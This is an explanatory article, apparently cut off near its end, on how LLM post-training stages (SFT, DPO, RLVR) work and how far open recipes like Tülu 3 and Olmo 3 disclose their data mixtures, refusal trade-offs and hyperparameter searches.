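# What open post-training recipes and closed system cards disclose about training decisions

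## Post-training decisions and the documents that describe them

During pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, a large language model learns from web pages, academic papers and code to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

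Post-training is all the training between those two answers. It affects what a model can do as well as how it responds. When the institute revised the post-training of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, and left most of the pretraining unchanged, the model's average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

### The usual stages

Supervised finetuning (SFT) generally comes first. Developers train the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give, such as "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is Paris." Training works as it does in pretraining, except that developers score the model only on the response, so it learns to write answers and not questions. Other models now write much of this material. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used about 939,000 prompts at this stage and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write many of the responses.

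Next often comes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, one marked better. Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One response tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it; the other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. Mark the warmer one as better and the three texts together make a DPO item. Let g(y) measure how much more probable the training has made a response y:

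$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Training then tries to raise this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y<sub>c</sub> the chosen response and y<sub>r</sub> the rejected one. π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a frozen copy from before the stage began. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The quantity grows when, relative to that copy, the chosen response gains probability and the rejected one loses it. DPO needs no separate reward model, unlike the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model on such pairs and then train the language model to earn high scores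 from it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only prompts and a way to check the answers, without prewritten responses. One prompt might ask for the 50th Fibonacci number, with 12,586,269,025 stored as the solution. Another might ask for exactly three paragraphs, which a program can count. The model writes attempts, the program rewards those that pass, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable.

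Tülu 3 uses SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, but many developers depart from this sequence. The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated SFT and reinforcement learning for its R1 model. Several developers now train specialist models and then train a single final model to imitate them.

### Three kinds of decision

Whatever order the stages come in, people have to decide three things at each one. One is the data mixture, which means the datasets to include and the share each has. In the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, about 12% of the prompts concern safety or requests that the model should decline, a share that the SFT method does not determine.

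Developers also choose the hyperparameters, the settings fixed before a run, such as the number of passes over the data or the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Theory offers little help in choosing these values, so teams try several. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran SFT at four learning rates in parallel for the larger model in *Olmo 3*, a later release from the Allen Institute. Each run took 36 hours on 256 processors.

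The last decision is which model to release. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run. They may also repeat the run with a different seed (the number that fixes its random choices) or average the weights of several runs into a merged model. The resulting models can differ noticeably in performance. Three SFT runs of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 that differed only in their seed averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 on the team's tests.

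### How many refusals are enough

Much of this is engineering, but the decisions also affect users. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests will usually add examples of refusal to the SFT data, and the number of examples also changes how the model responds to people with ordinary requests.

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five Arabic-capable models on refusals alone. Three of the models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two were doing so by the thirtieth. Mixing in harmless prompts with helpful answers helped the models distinguish somewhat between harmful and harmless prompts. With 70 benign examples to every 30 refusals, ALLaM, one of the five, refused 94.7% of harmful prompts and 28.1% of harmless ones; at 95 to 5, the figures were 92.4% and 17.7%. Fanar refused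 only 79.0% of harmful prompts at 95 to 5. Zbib and colleagues did not equalise the training budgets, so these figures show which settings are workable but do not measure the effect of the ratio. The effect of a later DPO stage also varied by model, with one of the Qwen models refusing less across the board and Llama refusing more.

To choose among such settings, Zbib and colleagues required a model to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts. They describe this threshold as illustrative and call the target "a deployment choice, not a benchmark constant". An assistant for medical and legal questions presumably needs a different threshold from a moderation tool. Raising the threshold to 95% would have increased the share of harmless prompts refused by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and no tested version of Fanar refused 95% of harmful prompts.

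*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a team made the choice for a small Brazilian Portuguese model. The team had tried DPO without success. In one attempt the training metrics became almost perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. The team then turned to SFT with 1,539 refusals, and general-purpose examples made up only about a tenth of the first mixture. That model refused all 16 harmful prompts, but also 17 of 34 legitimate ones. Raising the number of general-purpose examples from 200 to 1,700 cut the wrongful refusals to 8, but the model then failed to refuse two harmful prompts. Some of the remaining mistakes involved people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, so the team added more helpful answers to such requests. They chose the third version, which refused 15 of 16 harmful prompts and 4 of 34 legitimate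 ones.

These tests are too small for the difference between 14 and 15 refusals to be meaningful. The drop from 17 wrongful refusals to 4 is stronger evidence of a real change. On larger tests, the chosen model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones.

The team then varied only the general share, from 10% to 60%, and identified 40% as the best using the harmonic mean of the two success rates. This formula gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering legitimate ones. A developer who considers one failure ten times worse than the other would need a different formula, and might well choose a different mixture.

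Other researchers have made the same kind of decision with less discussion. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested fifteen combinations of safety examples and examples meant to reduce over-refusal, and settled on 1,200 of each because the result looked balanced. In the *DataRx* (2026) experiments, safer models usually refused more harmless requests, but with one dataset a larger share of safety examples made the models less safe, possibly because the examples were noisy.

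### When a model gives the feedback

Developers increasingly use a language model, in place of paid annotators, to mark which response is better, but people still help decide what counts as better. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, the judging model receives a prompt, two responses and a set of principles that people wrote, and picks the response that fits the principles better. Newer schemes use rubrics, which list criteria for a particular prompt, and a model often drafts these too. But in one set of drafting instructions that Lambert reprints, the developers fixed the weights in advance, which affects which answers are rewarded. They assigned 1 to 5 for points that a good answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common mistakes.

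A judging model's own post-training also affects how it scores answers. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score their model's answers and found that it would not score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer was. Those two questions had dropped out of the average unnoticed in eight earlier sets of results. This happened in testing, but a team that collects training labels from a judge could have the same problem.

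The preference labels in Tülu 3 are also synthetic. Lambert and colleagues still had to decide which pairs to keep, which variant of DPO to use, and which run to continue from.

### Who writes what, and for whom

Four kinds of document may record such decisions, and their writers have different readers in mind.

Research groups write reports for other researchers, who should be able to repeat and alter the work, so they also publish the artifacts. The Tülu 3 release includes the model as it stood after each stage and the recipe, which is the data, code, settings and order of stages needed to repeat the post-training. Ettinger and colleagues publish data, code and intermediate checkpoints from pretraining onward, which makes their release fully open. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, whatever its developer discloses about the training. Tülu 3's post-training is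 open, but its Llama base model is only open-weight.

Companies with open-weight models tend to publish a technical report, mainly for other laboratories and for engineers who may build on the model. They use it to show that the model performs well and to outline the method behind it. From these reports, Lambert could establish that Kimi K3 was made by combining nine specialist models, and DeepSeek V4 by combining more than ten. Xiaomi gave no number in its report on MiMo-V2-Flash, the first report to document this method. Companies usually withhold the data.

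System cards developed from the model card, which researchers proposed in 2019 as a statement of a model's intended use, its performance across groups of people and its known limitations. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) summarizes the principle behind these documents as the idea that a system should come with a record of how it was built and how it behaves. Current system cards mostly cover behavior. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them as "descriptions of the properties and risk profile of AI systems", and frontier companies commonly use the label for the reports that accompany their new models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) includes OpenAI and Meta among the publishers of system cards, and Microsoft and Google among the publishers of near equivalents. It says customers can use a card to find a system's known weaknesses and add safeguards around them. Customers don't need training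 details such as the learning rate to do this, so a system card can serve its purpose without the recipe. A reader who wants to know the training decisions will need another source, and Lambert notes that the makers of leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of their training.

A regulatory filing is a document that the law requires a company to write to show that it has met its duties. The company writes it for an authority and sometimes for the firms that build on its model, and the public may never see it. One example is the EU's Model Documentation Form, on which a provider records how a model was built.

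### Four levels of disclosure

A document's type is only a rough guide to what it discloses, because developers can describe the same decision in very different amounts of detail. Four levels of disclosure are worth distinguishing, and the Manacá refusal data covers all four.

| Level | What a reader learns | The Manacá case |
|---|---|---|
| Result | How the released model behaves | It refuses 97.2% of harmful test prompts and 9.2% of legitimate ones |
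| Setting | What the developers used | 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers and 1,700 general examples, in three passes |
| Alternatives | What else they tried, and how it did | Three failed DPO attempts, two earlier mixtures, a later scan of six general shares |
| Reason | Why they preferred one option | Earlier mixtures led the model to refuse too many legitimate requests, including some about a friend in crisis |

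A reader who knows only the result can decide whether to use the model, but can't tell whether a version with half the wrongful refusals was possible. Knowing the setting lets others repeat the work. Readers need the alternatives to see whether the developers gave anything up, and the reason for the choice to see what they valued, which is the part an outsider might want to dispute.

Disclosure at any level can mislead. Menezes and colleagues released a model with a 48% general share. Their scan favoured 40%, but they ran it after choosing the model, so it cannot explain their choice. Zbib and colleagues labelled their runs by the order of the examples in the training files, but then reported that the software had reshuffled the examples by default, so the models were not necessarily trained on them in that order.

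## How open recipes disclose the data mixture

The Manacá team worked with about 3,500 training examples and could trace particular mistakes to gaps in them. Larger releases are harder to reason about. The Tülu 3 SFT mixture, which the Allen Institute published in November 2024, has 939,344 prompts from 19 datasets. Lambert and colleagues had to decide how much of each dataset to use, with few public examples to follow. By their count, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had publicly released post-training data.

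### From weak skills to a mixture

The team first trained Llama 3.1 on the data from the previous version, Tülu 2, and looked for skills in which the result lagged behind the best models. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 14.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 42.3 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

For each skill, they then trained specialist models on mixtures aimed only at that skill and kept the mixture that scored highest on it, ignoring every other test. The specialist's score served as a rough upper bound on what a general model could reach with the same data.

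Next the team combined the specialist mixtures into a first general one. They then added datasets for skills that still lagged, dropped weaker datasets, cut down very large ones and removed material that overlapped with the tests. The paper charts five intermediate versions. The first three improved because of new datasets, and the last two scored slightly lower when the team removed the overlapping material.

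The team made some choices for reasons other than scores. It excluded ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who posted the conversations had not agreed to their use in training, and used WildChat, another collection of real conversations, instead. The team also published a spreadsheet of the datasets it had considered.

Where public data ran short, the team generated its own. It gave a model one of about 250,000 character descriptions, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked for a problem to suit that character. Varying the characters helps keep the model from repeating the same few problems. This "persona" data makes up about 30% of the final mixture and two thirds of its mathematics.

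| Category | SFT prompts | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% | Persona problems, NuminaMath, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% | Evol CodeAlpaca, persona problems |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% | WildChat |
| Safety and requests to decline | 110,983 | 11.8% | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% | FLAN v2 |
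| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% | Aya |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3.2% | Persona instructions |

Lambert and colleagues publish the number of prompts in each dataset, so readers can calculate its share of the mixture. They also give the size of each source, which shows how much they left out. OpenMathInstruct 2 has almost 22 million prompts, of which they used 50,000. WildChat and Aya each supplied exactly 100,000. The round numbers suggest that people set the caps by hand. The stated policy of downsampling large datasets explains why there are caps, but not why one is 50,000 rather than 200,000.

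The shares are percentages of prompts, but the team weighted every token equally in training, so a long worked solution counts for more than a two-sentence refusal. Safety's share of the training signal is therefore probably below 12%. Readers can calculate the exact figure by downloading the data and counting tokens.

Other researchers have used the data. *CausalMix* (2026) tests a method for choosing data mixtures on the Tülu 3 SFT data, minus the multilingual part. It takes its measures of data quality from OpenDataArena, a collection of nearly 25 million examples, each scored on 30 metrics.

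Even very small entries belong in a published list of the data mixture. The Tülu 3 mixture includes 24 prompts with handwritten answers, each repeated ten times. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) added 2,000 labelled examples to otherwise identical finetuning data to teach a model to tell human writing from AI writing. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it mistook human writing for AI writing and vice versa. Those 2,000 examples would be 0.2% of a mixture as large as Tülu 3's, and they would not be visible in a table of broad categories.

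### Keeping test questions out

Public training sets often contain questions from the tests that developers use, and a model trained on those questions scores higher than it should. Lambert and colleagues published their rule for detecting these questions. They compare each test question with each training prompt and find every run of eight tokens that appears in both. A question counts as overlapping if these runs cover more than half of its tokens for any single prompt. They consider a dataset contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in any test.

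The team used development evaluations to make decisions and held back unseen evaluations until those decisions were final. It removed any dataset that was contaminated with an unseen evaluation. When a dataset overlapped with a development evaluation, the team removed the whole dataset only if the model did about as well without it. Otherwise, it deleted just the matching examples. This removed 11.3% of the examples in NuminaMath-TIR, which overlapped with MATH, and 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, which overlapped with the safety tests.

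This method can catch a mathematics problem with only the numbers changed, but it would probably miss a thorough paraphrase. The team also tried comparing prompts by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on a similar subject. Ettinger and colleagues later used the same tool for Olmo 3, with the same eight-token runs and 50% threshold. They added exceptions for stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which had caused false alarms.

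### What the Tülu 3 ablations measure

Once the mixture was final, Lambert and colleagues ran ablations on the 8-billion-parameter model, removing one ingredient at a time and retraining. The table gives some of the scores. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare chat responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. IFEval-OOD is an unseen evaluation with 52 kinds of constraint that are not in IFEval.

| SFT mixture | Development average | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety | IFEval-OOD |
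|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.1 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 | 17.6 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 | 20.8 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 17.6 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 | 18.0 |
| Without mathematics | 58.2 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 | 18.3 |

Five runs on the full mixture that differed only in their seed had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1. The losses in average score are all above one point, so seed variation probably doesn't explain them.

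Removing the safety data lowers the safety score by 18.4 points and changes every other development score by less than two points. Lambert and colleagues conclude that safety data is largely independent of the other data. If this holds for other models, a developer could not easily justify using little safety data by arguing that more would reduce capability. They also report that contrastive prompts, harmless requests that resemble ones the model should decline, helped prevent needless refusals. The ablation table has no row for these prompts, so the size of their effect is unclear.

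Removing the persona data lowers the IFEval score by 19 points but raises the IFEval-OOD score slightly, from 17.6 to 18.0. Lambert and colleagues generated the persona instructions from the same 25 kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. The data evidently taught the model those kinds, and there is no sign that it taught a wider skill. Readers would have had no reason to doubt the IFEval score if it had been published alone. The team acknowledges that its choices overfitted to the development tests in this case.

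The table also lets a reader correct the paper's text. The text lists GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, among the scores that drop without persona data, but in the table it rises from 76.2 to 76.8.

All these ablations remove an ingredient completely. The team also trained on smaller samples of the whole mixture, keeping the proportions the same, and found that scores improved on average up to the full size. Neither experiment halved or doubled the share of safety data, so the published evidence shows that 12% is much better than none, but not that it is better than 6%.

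### Choosing a lower average

Readers can see the developers' judgment most clearly in the preference mixture. For most prompts in it, four models each wrote a response and an LLM judge rated them. The team marked the highest-rated response as chosen and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower ratings. It then tried different combinations of prompt sources and published results for 14 of them, which it calls "some" of these experiments. Their averages range from 60.54 to 62.27.

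The institute did not release the top mix. Its released mix for the 8-billion-parameter model appears to match the runner-up, which scored 61.99. The runner-up adds Persona IF, a set of 19,890 pairs for instruction following, to the top mix. To make each pair, the team took a prompt with its constraints and its original response, then had a model relax one constraint. The answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response. For instance, if the original prompt asked for exactly three paragraphs, the rejected response might be a good answer in five.

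Lambert and colleagues explain that they wanted a satisfying average together with a good IFEval score. IFEval already counts towards the average, so in effect they gave instruction following extra weight. They gave up only 0.28 points for it, which is about the same as the spread between the SFT seeds, so the two mixes may be equally good overall.

The paper gives both options and the motive, so a reader can disagree with the decision. The IFEval-OOD result might be a reason to disagree, since Persona IF consists of the same kind of instructions that failed to transfer during SFT. But the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval-OOD score rose from 17.6 to 23.9 in the preference stage. The 70-billion-parameter model, which had no Persona IF in its preference mixture, barely changed on IFEval or IFEval-OOD. That would fit with Persona IF being useful, but the larger model started from a much higher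 IFEval score and its mixture also differed in other data.

The team explains less about the larger model's mixture. That mixture has 334,302 pairs, compared with 271,409 for the smaller model, and replaces Persona IF with 82,783 pairs built on WildChat prompts that the SFT stage had not used. The team ran most of its experiments on the smaller model, where a mix that appears to match the larger model's averaged only 61.55. The explanation about Persona IF applies to the smaller model. For the larger one, the team gives the general aim of a high average and strong targeted skills, along with a few comparisons, one of which reversed when the learning rate changed.

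The published list of 14 mixes is also limited because it gives only average scores. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 on safety after SFT, 87.2 after DPO, and 85.5 in its final version. Most of the decline came from jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into complying. On one set of these, the score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 62.0 for the final model. Over the same stages, the model improved slightly on XSTest, where many prompts only sound dangerous. Some of the other 13 mixes may have preserved more resistance to jailbreaks, but readers can't tell which from the averages.

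The paper reports experiments that failed. Persona pairs for mathematics and coding did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average, so the team left them out. Pairing the same prompts with more responses did not help either, and 383,000 pairs did about as well as 64,000. Half of the 29,946 prompts for the RLVR stage are mathematics problems, and half have checkable constraints. For its largest model, the team kept only the MATH training problems, explaining that the model had little left to gain on GSM8K and that the constraint prompts had not helped much in early runs.

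### Dolci, a year later

Ettinger and colleagues released the post-training data for Olmo 3 as Dolci, with separate datasets for each stage and each type of model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

The SFT data for the smaller Think model contains 2,268,468 examples, more than twice as many as Tülu 3's. Mathematics and science account for 42%, coding for 30%, chat and instruction following for 20%, and safety for 4%. The safety share is a third of Tülu 3's, but the number of safety examples (89,642) is only about a fifth lower. Repetition inflates the other categories. The largest mathematics set has 752,997 examples, but each problem appears about 16 times with different solutions, so it contains roughly 47,000 distinct problems.

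To choose the mixture, the team trained one model on a base of 100,000 reasoning examples and others on that base plus up to 100,000 examples from a single category. This takes much less compute than retraining on the full mixture each time, and it reveals trade-offs. Adding persona instructions raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 35.4 to 25.0.

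The team found that each dataset generally helped on at least one test, and included at least some of every dataset it had tried. Helping on one of the table's nine tests is a low bar. Replacing the code in the base with NVIDIA's Nemotron code data lowered eight of the nine scores, including those on both coding tests. Only the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, improved, by two points, and Ettinger and colleagues class GPQA among their noisiest tests. The final mixture still includes 113,777 examples of Nemotron code. Using a dataset to replace another is different from adding it to a large mixture, so the team may have had good reasons to keep the Nemotron code, but they don't appear in the published table.

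The table also has no safety column, so unlike Tülu 3, it doesn't show how the safety data affected safety. After SFT, the larger Think model scored 64.8 on safety and the larger Instruct model scored 92.1. The difference could come from the reasoning format, the amount of safety data, or something else. The experiments also used a checkpoint from the previous generation, OLMo 2, so they are a less direct guide to the released model than the Tülu 3 ablations are to its own.

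For the preference stage, the reasons for choosing the responses are much better documented than the reasons for choosing the prompts. The team first tried further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open-weight model, and the average on ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. It then used the same answers as the chosen responses in DPO, with answers from a far weaker Qwen model as the rejected ones, and the average rose to 72.9. The contrast between the two responses was useful even though imitating the stronger model's answers had lowered the average. Experiments with long reasoning were too expensive, so the team chose the prompts by taking the three best mixes from its work on the Instruct model, generating reasoning responses for them and keeping the mix that did best.

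Limits on computing power had an even greater effect on the reinforcement learning data. Ettinger and colleagues say they could not test the full range of datasets. They ran individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps, watched the trends and occasionally checked that a combined mixture trained stably. The final set has 104,869 prompts, with 29% each for mathematics and instruction following, 22% for coding and 20% for general chat. Mathematics and instruction following have slightly larger shares because they "seemed the most effective" in the single-dataset runs. The larger model received the same mixture because time and computing power were short.

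Some decisions about content rested on staff judgment. The team removed requests that the model could not fulfil, such as those for images, and checked the effect with a vibe test, in which staff try the model and judge it informally. It also filtered out examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. The main description lists this filter among routine clean-up steps, though a reader interested in a model's politics might consider it the most important of them.

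### Two releases from 2026

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the report on a family of Portuguese models, gives the SFT mixture in tokens, a unit closer than Tülu 3's to the weight each category has in training. General instruction following makes up 80% of about 874 million tokens, mathematics and step-by-step reasoning 3%, and coding 0.3%. The developers kept only examples with a quality score of at least 4.5, except in general instruction following, so the threshold did not apply to four fifths of the data. The preference data for the Instruct models consists of 28,437 pairs, all about safety, with 71% labelled harmless and 29% harmful. The tables are as precise as Tülu 3's, but they show only the mixtures used, not how alternatives scored.

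*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares data mixtures for Soofi S, but only for pretraining. The developers tested candidate mixtures on a small model to choose a good family of data, and did not expect it to predict the final model's scores. The data also shows that the boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear. The last part of pretraining, which teaches the model to handle long documents, draws on a pool that includes about 14.9 million SFT-style documents on code, mathematics and general subjects. Ettinger and colleagues likewise trained Olmo 3 on instructions and reasoning examples before post-training began. A complete list of the post-training data can therefore leave out many of the examples from which a model learned to answer questions.

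### How far the disclosure goes

All the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 mixtures reach the first level of disclosure because the developers publish test results after each stage. The developers also publish each mixture in full, so their accounts of the mixtures differ only in the alternatives and reasons they give.

| Mixture | Setting | Alternatives | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | Complete | Whole ingredients removed, after the choice | Given for most sources, not for amounts |
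| Tülu 3 preference, 8B | Complete | 14 results, averages only | Given, including the preference for IFEval |
| Tülu 3 preference, 70B | Complete | A few comparisons | General aim only |
| Dolci Think SFT | Complete | Seven small variants, no safety score | Each dataset helped on some test |
| Dolci Think reinforcement learning | Complete | Single domains against the mixture | Trends in short runs, and cost |

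The evidence for the amounts is weak throughout, because none of these experiments varies the share of safety data while holding the rest constant, as the Manacá team did with its general examples. Cost is a good reason not to run such a test in reinforcement learning, where a single run of the smaller Think model took about 15 days at first, but it is a weaker reason for SFT on a small model. Lambert and colleagues trained the final 8-billion-parameter SFT model in six hours on 32 processors. Six such runs, each with a different share of safety data, would use 1,152 processor-hours. That would cost about $2,300 before testing, at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use for their own estimate.

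## How open recipes disclose hyperparameters and the searches behind them

When developers test different shares of safety data, the learning rate they choose could determine which share does best. Changing the learning rate reversed the ranking of two preference mixtures for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. A published setting is therefore hard to judge unless readers also know which values the developers rejected and what data they tested them on.

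### What the settings control

At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights so that the model would do better on them, and makes a small change in that direction. The batch size is the number of examples in a step, and the learning rate scales the change. An epoch is one pass over the whole dataset. Two epochs over the 939,344 SFT prompts, in batches of 128, take about 14,700 steps. During a run, the learning rate usually rises from zero in a short warm-up and then falls steadily.

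Most of the final Tülu 3 settings below come from the paper's tables. The paper gives conflicting values for the warm-up and β of the larger model's RLVR run, so those two settings come from the released code.

| Stage and model | Learning rate | Batch size | Length of run | Warm-up | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 2 epochs | 3% | n/a |
| SFT, 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 2 epochs | 3% | n/a |
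| DPO, 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 1 epoch | 10% | 5 |
| DPO, 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 1 epoch | 10% | 5 |
| RLVR, 8B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 224 | 100,000 responses | None | 0.05 |
| RLVR, 70B | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 640 | 400,000 responses | 10% | 0.07 |

The learning rate falls tenfold between SFT and DPO, and the larger model has a lower rate at every stage. For DPO, Lambert and colleagues explain that developers commonly lower the rate when finetuning larger models. At least in pretraining, the rate doesn't always fall as models grow. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the report on an earlier generation of the institute's fully open models, gives peak pretraining rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9 × 10⁻⁴ for the 13-billion and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the 32-billion.

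### What β does in DPO and RLVR

In both DPO and RLVR, β keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Standard DPO multiplies β by the gap between g(y<sub>c</sub>) and g(y<sub>r</sub>), which measure how much more probable the chosen and rejected responses have become. With a large β, even a small gap brings σ close to 1, so further training can reduce the loss only slightly and the model doesn't move far.

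Tülu 3 uses a variant, length-normalized DPO, which divides each g by the number of tokens in the response, written |y|:

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{g(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{g(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]\right)$$

People and LLM judges both tend to prefer longer responses, and the division is meant to stop the model from learning that preference. It also changes the scale of β, so the team's value of 5 isn't directly comparable to the 0.1 it tried with standard DPO. Dividing 5 by the response length gives 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token response. Using β = 5 in standard DPO would therefore hold the model much closer to the frozen copy than the team did.

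In RLVR, β sets a penalty. The model writes a response y to the prompt x, and training tries to raise the average of

$$v(x,y) - \beta\,g(y)$$

where v is 10 if the program confirms the answer and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the model's own responses, g(y) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the frozen copy, so developers call β the KL penalty coefficient. With the smaller model's β of 0.05, a correct response with a g of 20 earns 10 − 1 = 9. Lambert and colleagues based the reward of 10 on pilot experiments and say they did not tune it further. That is useful to know, because β only has a meaning relative to the size of the reward.

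They did search for β, testing values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 in separate training runs on mathematics problems and on prompts with constraints. Lower values let the model move further from its starting point, which usually lowered its average score across all the tests. On the mathematics problems, moving further did not reliably earn more reward. For the final run of the smaller model, they tried values up to 0.15 and chose 0.05.

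### The search for DPO settings

The paper's most informative search compares methods and settings for the preference stage. The team started every run from the same early SFT checkpoint and used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. These are the DPO runs, all with a batch size of 32:

| Method | Learning rate | β | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | n/a | n/a | n/a | 55.7 |
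| Standard DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The length-normalized runs use the same method and data, but their scores differ by up to 10.5 points, while the 14 preference mixtures the team later compared differed by only 1.7. This comparison is loose because the two experiments started from different checkpoints, and any team would quickly discard a run that scored 46.8. Still, a developer who tried only one or two of the length-normalized settings could easily have concluded that the method does not work.

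With three epochs at the higher learning rate, the average score rises with β, but only until it matches that of the checkpoint without DPO. In those runs, a higher β seems mainly to have limited how much DPO lowered the score. Lowering the learning rate and stopping after one epoch also helped. All three changes keep the model closer to its starting checkpoint.

Lambert and colleagues conclude that length-normalized DPO works best, but the table only partly supports this. Standard DPO was run only once, for three epochs. At the same learning rate and number of epochs, it scored higher than two of the four length-normalized runs and tied with a third. The team says it tuned the length-normalized version further because only that version had beaten the starting checkpoint. That was a sensible use of limited computing power, but it leaves open whether standard DPO would have done as well with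 one epoch.

None of these runs used the final batch size either. The team trained the released models in batches of 128, four times as large as in these runs, so each epoch had a quarter as many steps. The smaller model's learning rate, β and number of epochs match those in the best row.

The team ran the published SFT search on an older base model and dataset, trying four learning rates and between two and seven epochs on Llama 3.0 with the Tülu 2 data. It then used the best values, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and two epochs, to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Those values were plausibly still good choices for the newer base model and data mixture, but the published charts don't show whether they were.

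Lambert and colleagues disclose both the alternatives and the reason for a smaller decision, the choice of chat template, which is the text that marks where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. They tested five templates, with average scores from 51.6 to 53.0, and chose the third best, at 52.8, because the best one would have complicated the later stages.

### When the learning rate changes the better mixture

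For the 70-billion-parameter model, the team tested learning rates on two preference mixtures. Mix 1 had generally performed well, and Mix 2 became the final mixture.

| Learning rate | Mix 1 | Mix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.12 | Not reported |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.06 | Not reported |

Mix 1 beats Mix 2 by 1.6 points at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rate the team used for the smaller model, but Mix 2 wins by 3.2 points at 2 × 10⁻⁷. This casts some doubt on any ranking of mixtures at a single learning rate. The list of 14 mixtures for the smaller model doesn't give each run's learning rate, so a reader can't tell whether a different rate would have changed the order.

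Chance may explain part of the reversal. Lambert and colleagues report one score for each combination, and three SFT runs of the same model differed by 2.6 points when only the seed changed. They don't report how much the seed matters in DPO. They conclude that lower rates do worse, but they show this only for Mix 1. For Mix 2, the chosen rate is the lowest with a published score, so a lower rate might have been better.

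### What a search costs

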